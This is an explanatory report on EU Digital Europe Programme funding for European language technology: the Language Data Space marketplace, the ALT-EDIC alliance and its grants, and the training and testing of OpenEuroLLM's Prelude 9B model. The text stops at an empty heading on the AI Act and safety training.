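# EU Digital Europe Programme funding of European language models and language technologies

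## The Digital Europe Programme and the Language Data Space, from 2021

The Digital Europe Programme, or DIGITAL, is the European Union's 2021–2027 fund for putting digital technology to use. A separate fund, Horizon Europe, supports research. Some of DIGITAL's money has gone to technology for Europe's languages, including the Language Data Space, an online marketplace for text, speech and other language data; projects of an alliance in which member states pool their language-technology work; and OpenEuroLLM, a consortium set up to develop an open-source language model. The marketplace is the oldest of these. It is based on the premise that Europe lacks the data to build good models for most of its languages, and that organisations with such data will share it if they have a safe way to sell it.

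### Language models and languages with little text

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which start out random. Training adjusts the parameters using a vast quantity of text so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular use by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers or Portuguese court rulings.

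Most large multilingual training sets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so languages with few web pages make up a tiny share of the data models learn from. Researchers call such languages under-resourced, a term that also covers a shortage of dictionaries, recordings and software. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (Rehm, Grützner-Zahn and Barth, 2025) describes most European languages as under-resourced, with the exception of English and, to a certain extent, French, Spanish and German. The EU has 24 official languages and more than 60 regional and minority ones.

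The shortage may matter less than it seems, because models trained on many languages can apply some of what they learn from the large ones to the small ones. Rehm and his co-authors point out that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma 2 score surprisingly well in Romanian, Slovenian and Slovak after training on little text in those languages. Nobody yet knows how much text a small language needs for this to work. The scores may also be misleading, because many of the tests centre on English and American culture, and some are machine translations of English originals.

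The EU was working on the shortage well before DIGITAL. The European Language Resource Coordination (2014–2023) collected texts, largely from public administrations, to improve machine translation. The European Language Grid (2019–2022) built a platform that by 2025 listed about 18,000 datasets and tools. The European Language Equality project (2021–2023) used that catalogue to score the technical support for each language and drew up a plan for a long-term funding programme. The European Parliament had called for such a programme in 2018, but Rehm and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no concrete action had followed and that EU funding for the plan looked unlikely. The marketplace is narrower than the proposed programme. The European Commission's *What is the relationship between LDS and ELG?* presents it as a continuation of the Grid, and *Common European Language Data Space*, a 2024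 slide deck by Rehm, Piperidis and colleagues, lists the earlier projects as prior experience of the four organisations that built it.

### How DIGITAL spends its money

The European Commission, the EU's executive, spends the fund through work programmes. Each programme usually covers two years or more and lists topics, with a budget and a type of funding for each. The Commission then opens a call on a topic, and organisations apply.

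Under a grant, the applicants design and run their own project and the EU pays a share of its cost. The applicants or their governments pay the rest. Philippe Gelin heads the Commission's sector for multilingualism and language technology. His paper *The Digital Europe Programme and the Common European Language Data Space* gives the EU's share for recent language projects as 50% for a simple grant, 75% for a grant supporting small and medium-sized firms, and 100% for a project that only coordinates the work of others. A consortium with a €10 million project and a simple grant has to raise €5 million elsewhere, which can be hard for a university.

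The Commission bought the Language Data Space through procurement, in which it specifies a service, takes bids, and pays the winner the full agreed price. The contractors therefore did not need to find matching funds, and the Commission kept the final say over the platform.

### The contract and the launch

The call for tenders opened on 11 July 2022 and closed on 22 September. The European Commission's *Language Data Space Call for Tenders* (2022) required the contractor to set up the marketplace's rules, build and run the software, and recruit users from business and government. Three groups bid. The winner was a consortium led by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), with the Athena Research Center in Athens, the Paris-based data distributor ELDA, and Tilde, a language-technology company in Riga.

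The full contract price is about €8 million, though published figures differ. The European Commission's award notice, *A Common European Language Data Space* (2023), gives €7,995,736.32 before VAT, for a contract concluded on 16 December 2022. Slator, a trade news site for the translation industry, reported €8 million. Gelin's slides on DIGITAL give €6 million, which leaves out an optional year. The contractors' 2024 slides list a budget of €6 million for 36 months, plus €2 million if the Commission renewed for another 12. The Commission took the option, and Gelin's 2026 slides, *The Alliance for Language Technology EDIC*, give the sum as "6+2" million and the contract's end date as the end of 2026.

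Work began in January 2023, and the marketplace opened in March 2025 with a test version of its software. At first, only selected institutions and companies had access, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes new initiative to support European cultural and linguistic diversity* (2025). A second test version followed in August 2025. Version 4.0.0 was due in early September 2026, according to an announcement in the European Commission's *News*.

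Gelin describes the Language Data Space as "fully operational" from January 2026. *Common European Language Data Space*, a May 2026 conference paper by the people who built it (Piperidis, Labropoulou and colleagues, 2026), still describes a "beta phase" in its abstract. The European Commission's release notes for version 3.0.0 support the builders' description, at least where money is involved. Participants could exchange datasets and models, but the invoicing component was a prototype that simulated payment, and language-processing services could be listed in the catalogue but not used.

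### How an exchange works

Each participant in the Language Data Space runs a copy of the same program, called a connector, on its own computers. The connectors communicate directly with one another, with no central data store. Rehm, Piperidis and colleagues (2024) described this design in the paper that accompanied their slides, and Piperidis (2025), in *The European Language Data Space*, showed the working steps at the launch. Suppose a Latvian broadcaster has transcripts of 3,000 hours of radio interviews, and a company in Helsinki wants to use them to fine-tune a model that writes Latvian subtitles.

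Both organisations first have to join. A legal representative of each fills in an online form and accepts the terms. Under the European Commission's *General Terms and Conditions of the Language Data Space*, membership is open to organisations established in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or a country associated with DIGITAL. The Commission is the governance body and can admit others for a year at a time. The contractors do the governance body's daily work. Once approved, each organisation installs its connector, receives the keys that prove its identity, and enters the connector in a central registry.

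The broadcaster then describes its transcripts, recording details such as language, format and size under a common scheme that other connectors can read. It points its connector to the files, which stay in the broadcaster's own storage. The files and their description together make up an asset. Next, the broadcaster writes a policy, a set of conditions in a standard notation that software can check. The asset and policy together form an offer. The broadcaster could, for example, use a ready-made policy in version 4.0.0 to restrict the offer to organisations under EU control. It also chooses a licence, either the platform's template or one of its own that the governance body has approved.

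The broadcaster's connector lists the offer in a local catalogue, which other participants' connectors search and copy at intervals. The broadcaster can also list the offer in the Central Catalogue, a public website. The Helsinki company could have found the transcripts there and read their size and licence conditions before joining, but only members can obtain the files.

When the company requests the transcripts, the broadcaster's connector checks the request against the policy. If the company qualifies and the two sides agree, they conclude a contract, which both connectors store. The company pays the agreed price, say €20,000, outside the system because the platform doesn't process payments. The prototype invoicing component can issue the bill and withhold access until the broadcaster confirms payment. The files then pass directly from the broadcaster's storage to the company's. The automatic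 check happens before this transfer, and the contract governs what the company does with its copy afterwards.

The central platform holds the registry of participants, the public catalogue, the shared vocabularies for describing data, and a record of concluded transactions, but never the transcripts themselves. This protects the broadcaster's control over them, but nobody inspects a dataset before it is transferred. The terms rule out any prior audit and make participants responsible for accuracy, quality and legality. If one of the interviewees had never agreed to such a use, the broadcaster would be responsible.

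### Whether owners of text will sell

A marketplace of this kind cannot supply most of the text for a large model. In the 2024 slides, Rehm and colleagues divide language data into research collections, which are good but small; web crawls, which are indispensable for their size but noisy and hard to move; and fresh material from publishers, broadcasters, libraries and call centres. Much of the research data was already in public repositories, and web crawls are too big to transfer easily between connectors. That leaves the fresh material for the marketplace to add, so its value depends on whether the owners of that material take part.

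The Commission had asked some of them at eight workshops between April and June 2022. The workshops had more than 100 attendees, and the Commission's *Language Data Space Workshop Report* records that all the attendees favoured the idea. This is weak evidence of willingness to sell, because attendees could express interest without committing to anything and the Commission had asked each of them to present the opportunities as well as the difficulties. Over half of the organisations on the attendance list came from the language-technology industry, including all four future contractors. The list also has three news agencies and four entries from publishing.

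Attendees would let others build tools from their data only if this did not interfere with their core business. Audiobook publishers wanted a guarantee that a buyer training speech recognition could not reassemble the books, for instance because software had shuffled the sentences first. Others worried about copyright clearance, paperwork and whether anonymisation would be legally sufficient. Some thought the project was underfunded, feared its results would be academic and far from market-ready, or expected global technology companies to profit unfairly.

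The design meets several of these demands. Owners keep their files, choose their buyers, and have a standard licence and a legal helpdesk. But the feature lists for versions 3.0.0 and 4.0.0 include no tool for shuffling a work's sentences before sale, so a publisher would have to do that itself. Shuffling also makes a book less useful for training language models than for training speech recognition. Speech recognition can learn from isolated sentences, but a language model learns partly from how one sentence follows another.

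Uptake has been modest. The project's user group, which organisations can join without trading anything, grew from 39 members in March 2024 to more than 100 by early 2025. Joining the marketplace itself requires vetting, and by about the start of 2026 the European Commission had admitted 48 organisations: 26 from industry, 11 from academia, 5 from the non-profit sector, 4 from public administration and 2 research infrastructures. The industry figure does not separate publishers and broadcasters from language-technology firms, so it does not show how many owners of fresh text have joined.

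The Commission's news items and release notes give no totals for datasets or exchanges. Anyone can browse the public catalogue, but it lists offers rather than sales. The central record of transactions would show the sales, but the governance board may consult it only when a participant complains.

The premise is still largely untested. The Language Data Space has 48 members, far fewer than the "thousands of participants" that Rehm and colleagues hoped for, but they expected that growth to take a few years, and the standard licence arrived only with version 3.0.0. With few buyers in the marketplace, owners also have little reason to install the software, even if they are willing to sell. But time is short. The contract ends at the end of 2026, and the terms allow the Commission to transfer its role to a third party.

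Some holders of language data do want to sell through a marketplace. In July 2026 the Mozilla Data Collective (2026), a rival platform, began to let organisations charge for datasets. Its early providers included TAUS and Pangeanic, which had attended the Commission's workshops in 2022. But both companies already dealt in language data, so their example is weak evidence of whether a newspaper or a broadcaster, whose main business is something else, would want to sell this way.

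The EU has also planned ways to obtain text without using this marketplace. *Data Union Strategy*, a summary of EU data policy by Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, lists several for 2026: a forum for public broadcasters and AI developers, a crowdsourcing drive for smaller European languages, and the opening of more than 30 million digitised cultural heritage objects to AI development.

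## The Alliance for Language Technologies and its grants, from 2024

The European Commission is preparing to hand the Language Data Space to the Alliance for Language Technologies, or ALT-EDIC, whose members are 17 EU countries and the Belgian region of Flanders. Its *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) puts the handover in the first quarter of 2027. The alliance also coordinates three projects with DIGITAL funding and takes part in a fourth, OpenEuroLLM. The four projects together cost about €88 million, of which the EU pays about €48 million.

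### A legal body that several governments share

A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is a type of legal body that the EU created in December 2022 through the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022). If Latvia, Ireland and Slovenia wanted to run a shared centre for testing language models, they could form an ordinary project consortium, but it would probably break up when its grant ran out, and one of the partners would have to sign the leases and hire the staff. An EDIC can sign leases and hire staff in its own name because every member state has to recognise it as a legal person.

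According to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, at least three member states must apply to set up an EDIC. They write its statutes, which set the members' contributions and voting rights, and the Commission then decides whether to establish it. Member states must hold a majority of the votes, and any other member state can join later on fair and reasonable terms. The members' contributions provide the basic budget, and the EDIC can also apply for EU and national grants. The idea is largely based on an older legal form for shared research facilities. Slides from an EOSC Future (2023) symposium on research data list its advantages as quick set-up and flexible operation.

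The European Commission argues that no member state could easily gather enough data and other resources on its own to build and adapt large language models. The alliance is also supposed to create data for languages with fewer than 10 million speakers, which commercial developers have less reason to collect. Pooling resources lets Latvia share the cost of software, computing and tests with countries that need the same things, though it does not produce more Latvian text.

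### Members, votes and fees

Ten member states applied to set up the alliance on 5 December 2023, and Greece joined the request in January. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024), dated 1 February, took effect on 7 February. Under the decision, the alliance has no fixed end date, and its seat is in Villers-Cotterêts, a town north-east of Paris. The alliance is liable for its own debts. Its members are liable only up to the amount of their contributions, and the EU is not liable. If the members wind up the alliance, they divide the remaining assets in proportion to what each has paid in, or pass them to a body that continues the work.

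Membership would cost Romania less than 400,000 lei (about €80,000) a year, according to *The Alliance for Language Technology EDIC*, slides from March 2026 in which Gelin urges the country to move from observer to member. At that rate, 17 states would contribute less than €1.4 million a year in total. Larger countries may pay more, but the alliance clearly depends on grants for any substantial work.

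The Assembly of Members makes the main decisions. According to CNR-ILC's *ALT-EDIC* (2026), France held the chair until 18 June 2026, when Fabio Pianesi of Italy took over, with Stefan Leijnen of the Netherlands as vice-chair. The alliance also has a supervisory board, and an industrial consortium gives companies a part in governance. The consortium had 38 companies, 20 of them French, when it formed in March 2025.

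Published membership lists differ, partly because countries joined at different times and only some lists count Flanders as a member. In the Commission's progress report of 17 June 2026, the full members are the 11 founders (France, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Greece, Ireland, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovenia, Latvia and Lithuania), six states that joined later (Spain, Czechia, Hungary, Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg) and Flanders. The observers are Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Estonia, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden and Iceland. The same report mentions Bulgaria's "intention to join as an observer", which appears to conflict with its listing as a full member. Germany is neither a member nor an observer, and Gelin's March slides list it only as "interested".

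### What the EU pays

The alliance's four DIGITAL projects cost €88 million in total, of which the EU pays a little over half. At the alliance's inauguration on 20 March 2025, two French ministers announced that it had won the four grants, but they gave the full €88 million as the funding it would receive. Artefact, a consultancy that belongs to the industrial consortium, published the announcement.

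| Project | Dates | Total cost (€ million) | EU contribution (€ million) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-EDIC4EU | January 2025 – December 2028 | 4.00 | 4.00 | Coordination, mapping and an evaluation centre |
| OpenEuroLLM | February 2025 – January 2028 | 37.40 | 20.65 | Training base models |
| LLMs4EU | March 2025 – February 2028 | 39.99 | 20.00 | Collecting data and adapting models for five sectors |
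| LLM-BRIDGE | September 2025 – August 2028 | 6.80 | 3.40 | Supporting start-ups |
| **Total** | | **88.19** | **48.05** | |

DevelopmentAid's *Large Language Models for the European Union* (2025) gives a total of €39,994,450 for LLMs4EU, and OpenAIRE's *LLMs4EU* gives an EU contribution of €19,997,225.21, or half. The more than 70 partners therefore have to find the other half, about €20 million, which is an average of less than €290,000 each.

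*OpenEuroLLM*, from the EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, confirms that the EU is contributing €20.65 million to the project of the same name. Press reports put the project's total budget at €37.4 million, which Gelin's slides round up to €40 million. On the press figure, the EU's share is 55%, although Gelin says the grant pays 75%. The share is probably lower because this type of grant pays 75% of costs only for small and medium-sized firms and 50% for everyone else, as it does in DIGITAL's current work programme. If the same rates apply here, such firms account for about €7.8 million of the costs, and universities, computing centres and other larger organisations for the rest.

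The EU's contribution to LLM-BRIDGE is less certain. Gelin's slides give €6.8 million as the project's cost in one place, but elsewhere list the same figure alongside the EU's contributions to the other three. It is probably the cost, because only then do the four costs add up to the €88 million in the French announcement. At the 50% rate Gelin gives, the EU would contribute €3.4 million.

Three of the projects came from DIGITAL's 2024 calls. In its slides, the European Commission (2024) set aside €20 million for data and fine-tuning, €4 million for coordination and €25 million for an open-source foundation model, a broadly trained model that others can adapt. The coordination call, DIGITAL-2024-AI-06-LANGUAGE-02, ran from 29 February to 29 May 2024, according to EuroAccess' *Alliance for Language Technologies*, and led to ALT-EDIC4EU. OpenEuroLLM came from the foundation-model call, DIGITAL-2024-AI-06-FINETUNE.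 LLMs4EU won its grant under DIGITAL-2024-AI-B-06-LANGUAGE, whose call document the Commission published in July 2024.

The alliance itself receives only part of the EU's €48 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, in which the alliance is one of many participants. In the projects the alliance coordinates, it shares the grants with its partners.

### From a base model to a product

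The projects are meant to build on one another. According to the *ALT-EDIC4EU* project page of ÚFAL (Charles University's language-technology institute), OpenEuroLLM builds the pre-trained models, LLMs4EU adapts them for particular industries, and ALT-EDIC4EU coordinates and evaluates. LLM-BRIDGE, which began later, helps young companies turn language models into products.

These projects could, for example, each contribute to a multilingual guide for tourists. OpenEuroLLM trains a base model on text in all the EU's official languages. A tourism company in LLMs4EU could then fine-tune it on descriptions of museums and monuments, some of which it might license through the Language Data Space. The evaluation centre that ALT-EDIC4EU is setting up could test whether the guide's Slovenian answers are as accurate as its English ones. A start-up could use the fine-tuned model in its own travel app,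 with advice and computing time from LLM-BRIDGE.

The timetable makes the first handover difficult. *OELLM's Deliverables* schedules OpenEuroLLM's first models for 31 July 2026 and its final ones for 31 January 2028. LLMs4EU ends on 29 February 2028, so it would have one month to adapt the final models. The first model, Prelude 9B, came out in early December 2026, four months late, which leaves LLMs4EU just under 15 months to work with it. LLMs4EU probably had to rely mainly on other developers' models for its first 21 months. Its datasets, tests and fine-tuning methods can be applied to a new base model, but each sector's team would have to repeat the training and check the results again.

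### Results by late 2026

LLMs4EU covers energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science. Its partners met in Villers-Cotterêts during ALT-EDIC Week in June 2026. There, Arctur, the Slovenian company in charge of the tourism work, presented HeritAI, an assistant that answers visitors' questions about cultural sites, museums and events. Arctur's *LLMs4EU Partners Meet at ALT-EDIC Week 2026* (2026) describes the assistant as still in development.

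The science team had also begun design and testing. Alessio Miaschi, one of its researchers, announced a workshop paper on adapting models to answer questions, compare documents and review literature in the humanities and social sciences. The team tests how well a system finds and summarises sources, whether its answers can be traced back to them, and whether it makes things up. A panel of specialists then judges the system. These tests follow a common protocol that LLMs4EU drew up.

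ALT-EDIC4EU has nine partners, three of which (Athena, ELDA and Tilde) also built the Language Data Space. Its tasks, according to ILSP's *ALT-EDIC4EU*, are to build the alliance's infrastructure, set up the evaluation centre, keep a map of Europe's language technologies and models, and run training and events. ALT-EDIC's (2026) programme for its forum on 17 June included a talk called "Towards a European LLM Arena", by the alliance's director, Edouard Geoffrois, and Simon Zilinskas of the French culture ministry. The title suggests that the arena was still a plan. In such an arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are used to rank the models. This could help with the shortage of good tests in smaller languages if enough people vote in each one.

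The forum also had talks on OpenEuroLLM, LLM-BRIDGE, the evaluation of speech translation, and the language-technology strategies of seven countries. In August the alliance and Eindhoven University of Technology were due to hold a four-day summer school on data and evaluation, with support from LLMs4EU.

LLM-BRIDGE plans education, incubation and acceleration programmes for start-ups. The Finnish computing centre CSC, which will provide much of the processing power, also mentions connections to the Language Data Space on its page *LLM-BRIDGE*. Early in 2026, 28DIGITAL, one of the project's ten partners, announced a call offering up to €60,000 to an organisation that would run the incubation programme, a 12-week course for 30 young companies. A call for start-ups followed, with a deadline of 1 June. EuroCC Greece's *Opportunity for European AI Startups through LLM-BRIDGE* lists €25,000 for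 each of the five best. The two calls total up to €185,000 of the project's €6.8 million. Most of what the project offers is training, advice and access to computers.

In its June 2026 progress report, the Commission credits the alliance with "first results", but it describes what the four projects aim to do rather than what they have finished. LLMs4EU was then 15 months into a three-year grant, so unfinished prototypes were to be expected.

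### Whether the alliance is worth the extra layer

An alliance of governments adds a layer of coordination above projects that already have coordinators, and one drawback is the time it takes to get started. The alliance became fully operational only in January 2025, when it had a director and staff, 11 months after the Commission set it up. That is slow for a legal form promoted for its speed, although another EDIC created on the same day, for digital models of cities, did not appoint its director until November 2025.

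ALT-EDIC4EU also costs the EU €4 million, about 8% of its contribution to the four projects. Some of that pays for the evaluation centre and training, which are useful in themselves, so the overhead is less than €4 million. But the coordinators of the other projects have administrative costs too.

The alliance can offer continuity, because it can own a marketplace, a test centre or a collection of datasets and charge its members for their upkeep. An ordinary consortium has no obvious way to maintain these once its grant ends. DIGITAL can bring organisations from different countries together without the alliance. A university coordinates the DIGITAL grant for OpenEuroLLM, and German organisations take part in both OpenEuroLLM and LLM-BRIDGE although Germany has not joined the alliance.

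The Language Data Space will be the first large test of this. Its fourth year costs the Commission €2 million, more than the alliance would collect if 17 states paid fees at the Romanian rate. To run the marketplace on the same scale, the alliance will need higher fees, new grants or paying users.

### Money for 2025–2027 and afterwards

DIGITAL's last work programme offers less money specifically for language. The amended version, the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026), allocates €22.5 million to match new commitments by member states to existing or new EDICs, although one of its tables gives €20.5 million. The alliance can apply, but so can the four other EDICs that existed by the end of 2025 and any created later. An equal split among the five would give the alliance €4.5 million, compared with the €49 million that the 2024 calls set aside for language technology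 alone. The programme pays half for most such projects, so the members would have to contribute the same amount.

The programme lists no grant topic dedicated to language technology. Language projects can still compete under broader topics, such as generative AI for public administrations, but they need to show a benefit to the sector concerned as well as to a language.

The European Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund to replace DIGITAL and several other programmes in 2028. Its *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report* (2026) calls for the fund's digital investments to address the gaps identified in the Commission's yearly reports, and for national and regional plans to pay for some of the work. Language technology would have to compete for a place among those priorities. The four existing grants end in 2028, starting with OpenEuroLLM's in January and finishing with ALT-EDIC4EU's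 in December.

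## OpenEuroLLM from its launch to its first model, 2025 to 2026

OpenEuroLLM began on 1 February 2025 with 20 partners. In the 22 months before they released Prelude 9B, the partners gathered training data, tested their choices on small models, and applied for time on Europe's supercomputers.

### Partners and promises

Jan Hajič of Charles University coordinates the project. Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-led it at the launch. Charles University's launch announcement lists 20 partners. Eleven are universities or research organisations, including the universities of Helsinki, Oslo and Turku, three institutions in Tübingen and Eindhoven, and ALT-EDIC. Five are companies: AMD Silo AI, Germany's Aleph Alpha Research and ellamind, France's LightOn, and Spain's Prompsit. The other four are supercomputing centres in Spain, Italy, Finland and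 the Netherlands.

The partners promised a family of multilingual models that would comply with EU law and that companies and public bodies could fine-tune. The partners also promised to publish the data, software and test results along with the models. The project aims to cover all the official EU languages "and beyond", according to its home page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*.

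By July 2025 the consortium had a preliminary list of 36 languages. *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón et al., 2025) lists the EU's 24 official languages; Catalan, Basque and Galician; seven languages of countries that hope to join the EU; and Norwegian and Icelandic. It also counts the text available for each language in large public collections of web pages. Because the collections overlap, it uses the largest single count as a cautious measure.

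| Language | Tokens available, July 2025 (billion) |
|---|---|
| English | 17,039 |
| German | 449 |
| Finnish | 54 |
| Latvian | 12 |
| Irish | 0.8 |
| Maltese | 0.6 |

The English figure includes many repeated pages. In HPLT 2.0, another of the collections, English had 3.9 trillion tokens and the other 35 languages had about 3 trillion combined, mostly in the larger languages.

### Experiments with small models

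A full training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers usually test their choices on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. In August 2025, *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke et al., 2025) released baseline models with between 0.13 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on eight well-known datasets for up to 1 trillion tokens. A team with a new dataset can train a model of the same size on it and see whether it scores higher than the baseline.

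The consortium also worked with HPLT, a project that extracts text from web archives, to train models for individual languages, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents the project's third collection, which has 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, along with tests and trained models. Models of equal size make it easier to compare languages and can also reveal faulty tests. For example, if the Slovenian model scores no better than chance on a test that the others handle well, the Slovenian version of the test may be faulty.

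In a third set of experiments, the consortium trained a range of models with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens each, varying the share of each language. More English may improve a model's general knowledge, but it leaves less room for other languages. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published in March, said that the results would guide the consortium's larger models, but gave no scores. One model from the series that OpenEuroLLM has put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has "en-80pct" in its name, which suggests a mix with 80% English, close to what the consortium chose for Prelude.

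OpenEuroLLM also helped build *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), a dataset with fewer copyright problems. Most web pages carry no licence that allows reuse, so MixtureVitae prioritises permissively licensed text. It also includes worked examples of instructions and reasoning. According to OpenEuroLLM, it is the first permissive dataset to match or beat strong collections of ordinary web text such as DCLM, and it is especially good for mathematics and code. However, the nine sources that the consortium names for Prelude include DCLM but not MixtureVitae.

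### Making text for small languages

Adjusting the mix of training data cannot add new Maltese text, so the consortium decided to generate some. In May 2025, EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers and allot time on them, gave the effort 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. A GPU hour is one hour of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) describes the plan. Prompsit led the six-month project together with EuroLLM, a separate European effort to train open models. They extended a method that had been used to turn existing web pages into new training text for Nemotron-CC, an English dataset.

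EuroHPC JU reports that the work produced trillions of tokens, which the team tested by training small models on different mixtures. In July 2026, *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann et al., 2026) presented a collection of the same documents machine-translated into 36 languages.

Translation produces more training text in a small language, but the subject matter still comes from the source text. A model can learn Maltese grammar and vocabulary from a translated American article on mortgages, but it won't learn how mortgages work in Malta. It may also learn the translator's mistakes.

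### The search for computing time

The consortium had to apply for computing time separately from its grant. According to Hajič's slides from March 2025, it planned to use time left over from earlier projects, enter EuroHPC's regular calls during 2025, and ask for a larger "strategic" allocation later.

That allocation came in December 2025, when OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC machines: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The project was the first in AI to get strategic access at several EuroHPC centres. In March 2026 the consortium said it would need still more, and Hajič named computing time for the final models as the main remaining difficulty. The consortium also said it was looking to release a model with 8 billion parameters "by next summer", followed by a larger one.

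A rough calculation suggests how much training 10 million hours could support. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Prelude, with 9.1 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Sedlák reports in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* that Leonardo has Nvidia A100 chips. Assuming they ran at 40% of their standard peak speed, the run took about 1.2 million GPU hours, or seven weeks on the 1,024 chips that the consortium used. The allocation for generating synthetic text was more than twice as large.

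The next model is to have 32 billion parameters. Training it on the same number of tokens would take about 4.3 million hours on the same chips, so one run would probably fit within the December allocation. The consortium's request for more hours suggests it plans longer training, further experiments or a larger final model.

### The design of Prelude 9B

Prelude is a text-only, dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Its design closely follows Qwen 3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the consortium trained the parameters from scratch. The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 36 layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a second step processes the result. The model then uses the last layer's output to predict the next token.

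The consortium also trained its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It repeatedly merges pairs of text pieces that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare ones stay in fragments. A tokenizer built mainly from English text would split a long Finnish word into many fragments, making Finnish slower and more expensive to process. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports the consortium's test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages. Prelude's tokenizer, which has 262,144 entries, averaged 2.12 tokens per word, about 8% fewer than the 2.31 averaged by the consortium's own 128,000-entry version. The test doesn't compare either with other developers' tokenizers.

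The larger vocabulary adds parameters to the model. OpenEuroLLM reports 9,094,607,872 parameters, of which about 2.1 billion convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. With the smaller tokenizer, the same design would have about 8 billion parameters, which may explain why the 8B model in the March statement became a 9B model.

### Training data and the training run

OpenEuroLLM's release announcement, *Prelude 9B*, lists nine data sources. DCLM and Nemotron-CC contain English web text, FinePDFs contains text from PDF files, and HPLT 3.0 and MultiSynt/MT supply much of the multilingual text. Starcoder contains code, MegaMath and FineMath contain mathematics, and Olmo-mix is the training mix of an American open model. The list does not include the Language Data Space.

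The consortium's pages differ on the mix. The announcement lists 35 languages, while the OpenEuroLLM project page and the notes published with the checkpoints list 36. The project page also gives the share of English as about 80%, but the announcement and the checkpoint notes include mathematics and code in that 80%. The 80% probably does include them, since two of the three pages describe it that way and the project page mentions mathematics and code without giving them a separate share.

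The other languages therefore got about 2 trillion tokens. An equal split among 34 languages would give each about 60 billion, almost 100 times the Maltese web text that the consortium had found in July 2025. The real shares must be very uneven, unless the data for the smallest languages is almost entirely translations and repeated text. Scarcity only partly explains the 20% figure. HPLT 2.0 alone had about 3 trillion tokens in the languages other than English, so the consortium could have given at least the bigger ones a larger share.

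The consortium trained the model in 1.19 million steps of about 8.4 million tokens each. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rose during the first 4,000 steps and then stayed constant for most of the run. The consortium lowered it steadily over the last 20%, about 2 trillion tokens. This final phase, called annealing, lets the parameters settle, and developers often save their best data for it.

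In the main training run, the consortium trained Prelude on passages of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 1,900 words at the tokenizer's average. It later extended the limit to about 256,000 tokens, enough for a long book. GeekRadar points out that a model that accepts a document that long may still miss details in it.

### What outsiders can download and check

The whole release is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It includes the finished base model, the code and settings, the training logs, the test results, and the data for the main phase of training. It also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the consortium saved every 2,400 training steps, or about every 20 billion tokens.

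If a researcher found that Prelude put Czech endings on Slovak words, she could test earlier checkpoints to find roughly when the mistake began, then look at the data from that stage. She would still need an experiment to prove the cause. With an ordinary open-weight model, she could only measure the mistake and try to train it away.

Her search would fail if the mistake began in the annealing phase, because the consortium is still preparing the data for that phase for publication. About a fifth of the training text is therefore missing from a release that the announcement describes as "fully open, end to end". The consortium expects to release the version that follows instructions within weeks. Work on the 32B model has just begun.

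### The consortium's own tests

The announcement summarises tests in many languages without giving numbers. They include Belebele, which asks multiple-choice questions about short passages, and MultiBLiMP, which checks whether a model finds a grammatical sentence more probable than an ungrammatical one. The consortium ranks Prelude "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated". It calls Prelude "broadly competitive" with other fully open models of similar size on English tests from which it had removed questions found in the training data. It also ran more detailed tests in German, Norwegian and Finnish.

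KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), an article on a German AI site, compares the German-language results from the charts on the model card. On average, Prelude scores higher than EuroLLM 1.5 9B, the Swiss model Apertus 8B, the American Olmo 3 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B is clearly ahead of Prelude, although Prelude equals or beats it on a few tests, such as answering questions about a passage. In the multilingual comparison, Prelude and Qwen have about the same average.

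That is a good result for a first model, particularly against other models with published data. But the consortium chose the competitors and ran the tests, and had not specifically checked the German tests for overlap with the training data. A model trained on a lot of machine-translated English might also do better on tests translated from English than on questions written by native speakers.

Base-model scores are also a poor guide to how a finished assistant would perform. In a typical multiple-choice test, the tester checks which option the model gives the highest probability, and the model never writes an answer. A model can do well at this and still write clumsy Finnish, ignore part of a request or invent a source. According to the announcement, Prelude works best in languages with plenty of text, and users should not mistake fluency for accuracy.

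### The AI Act and safety training

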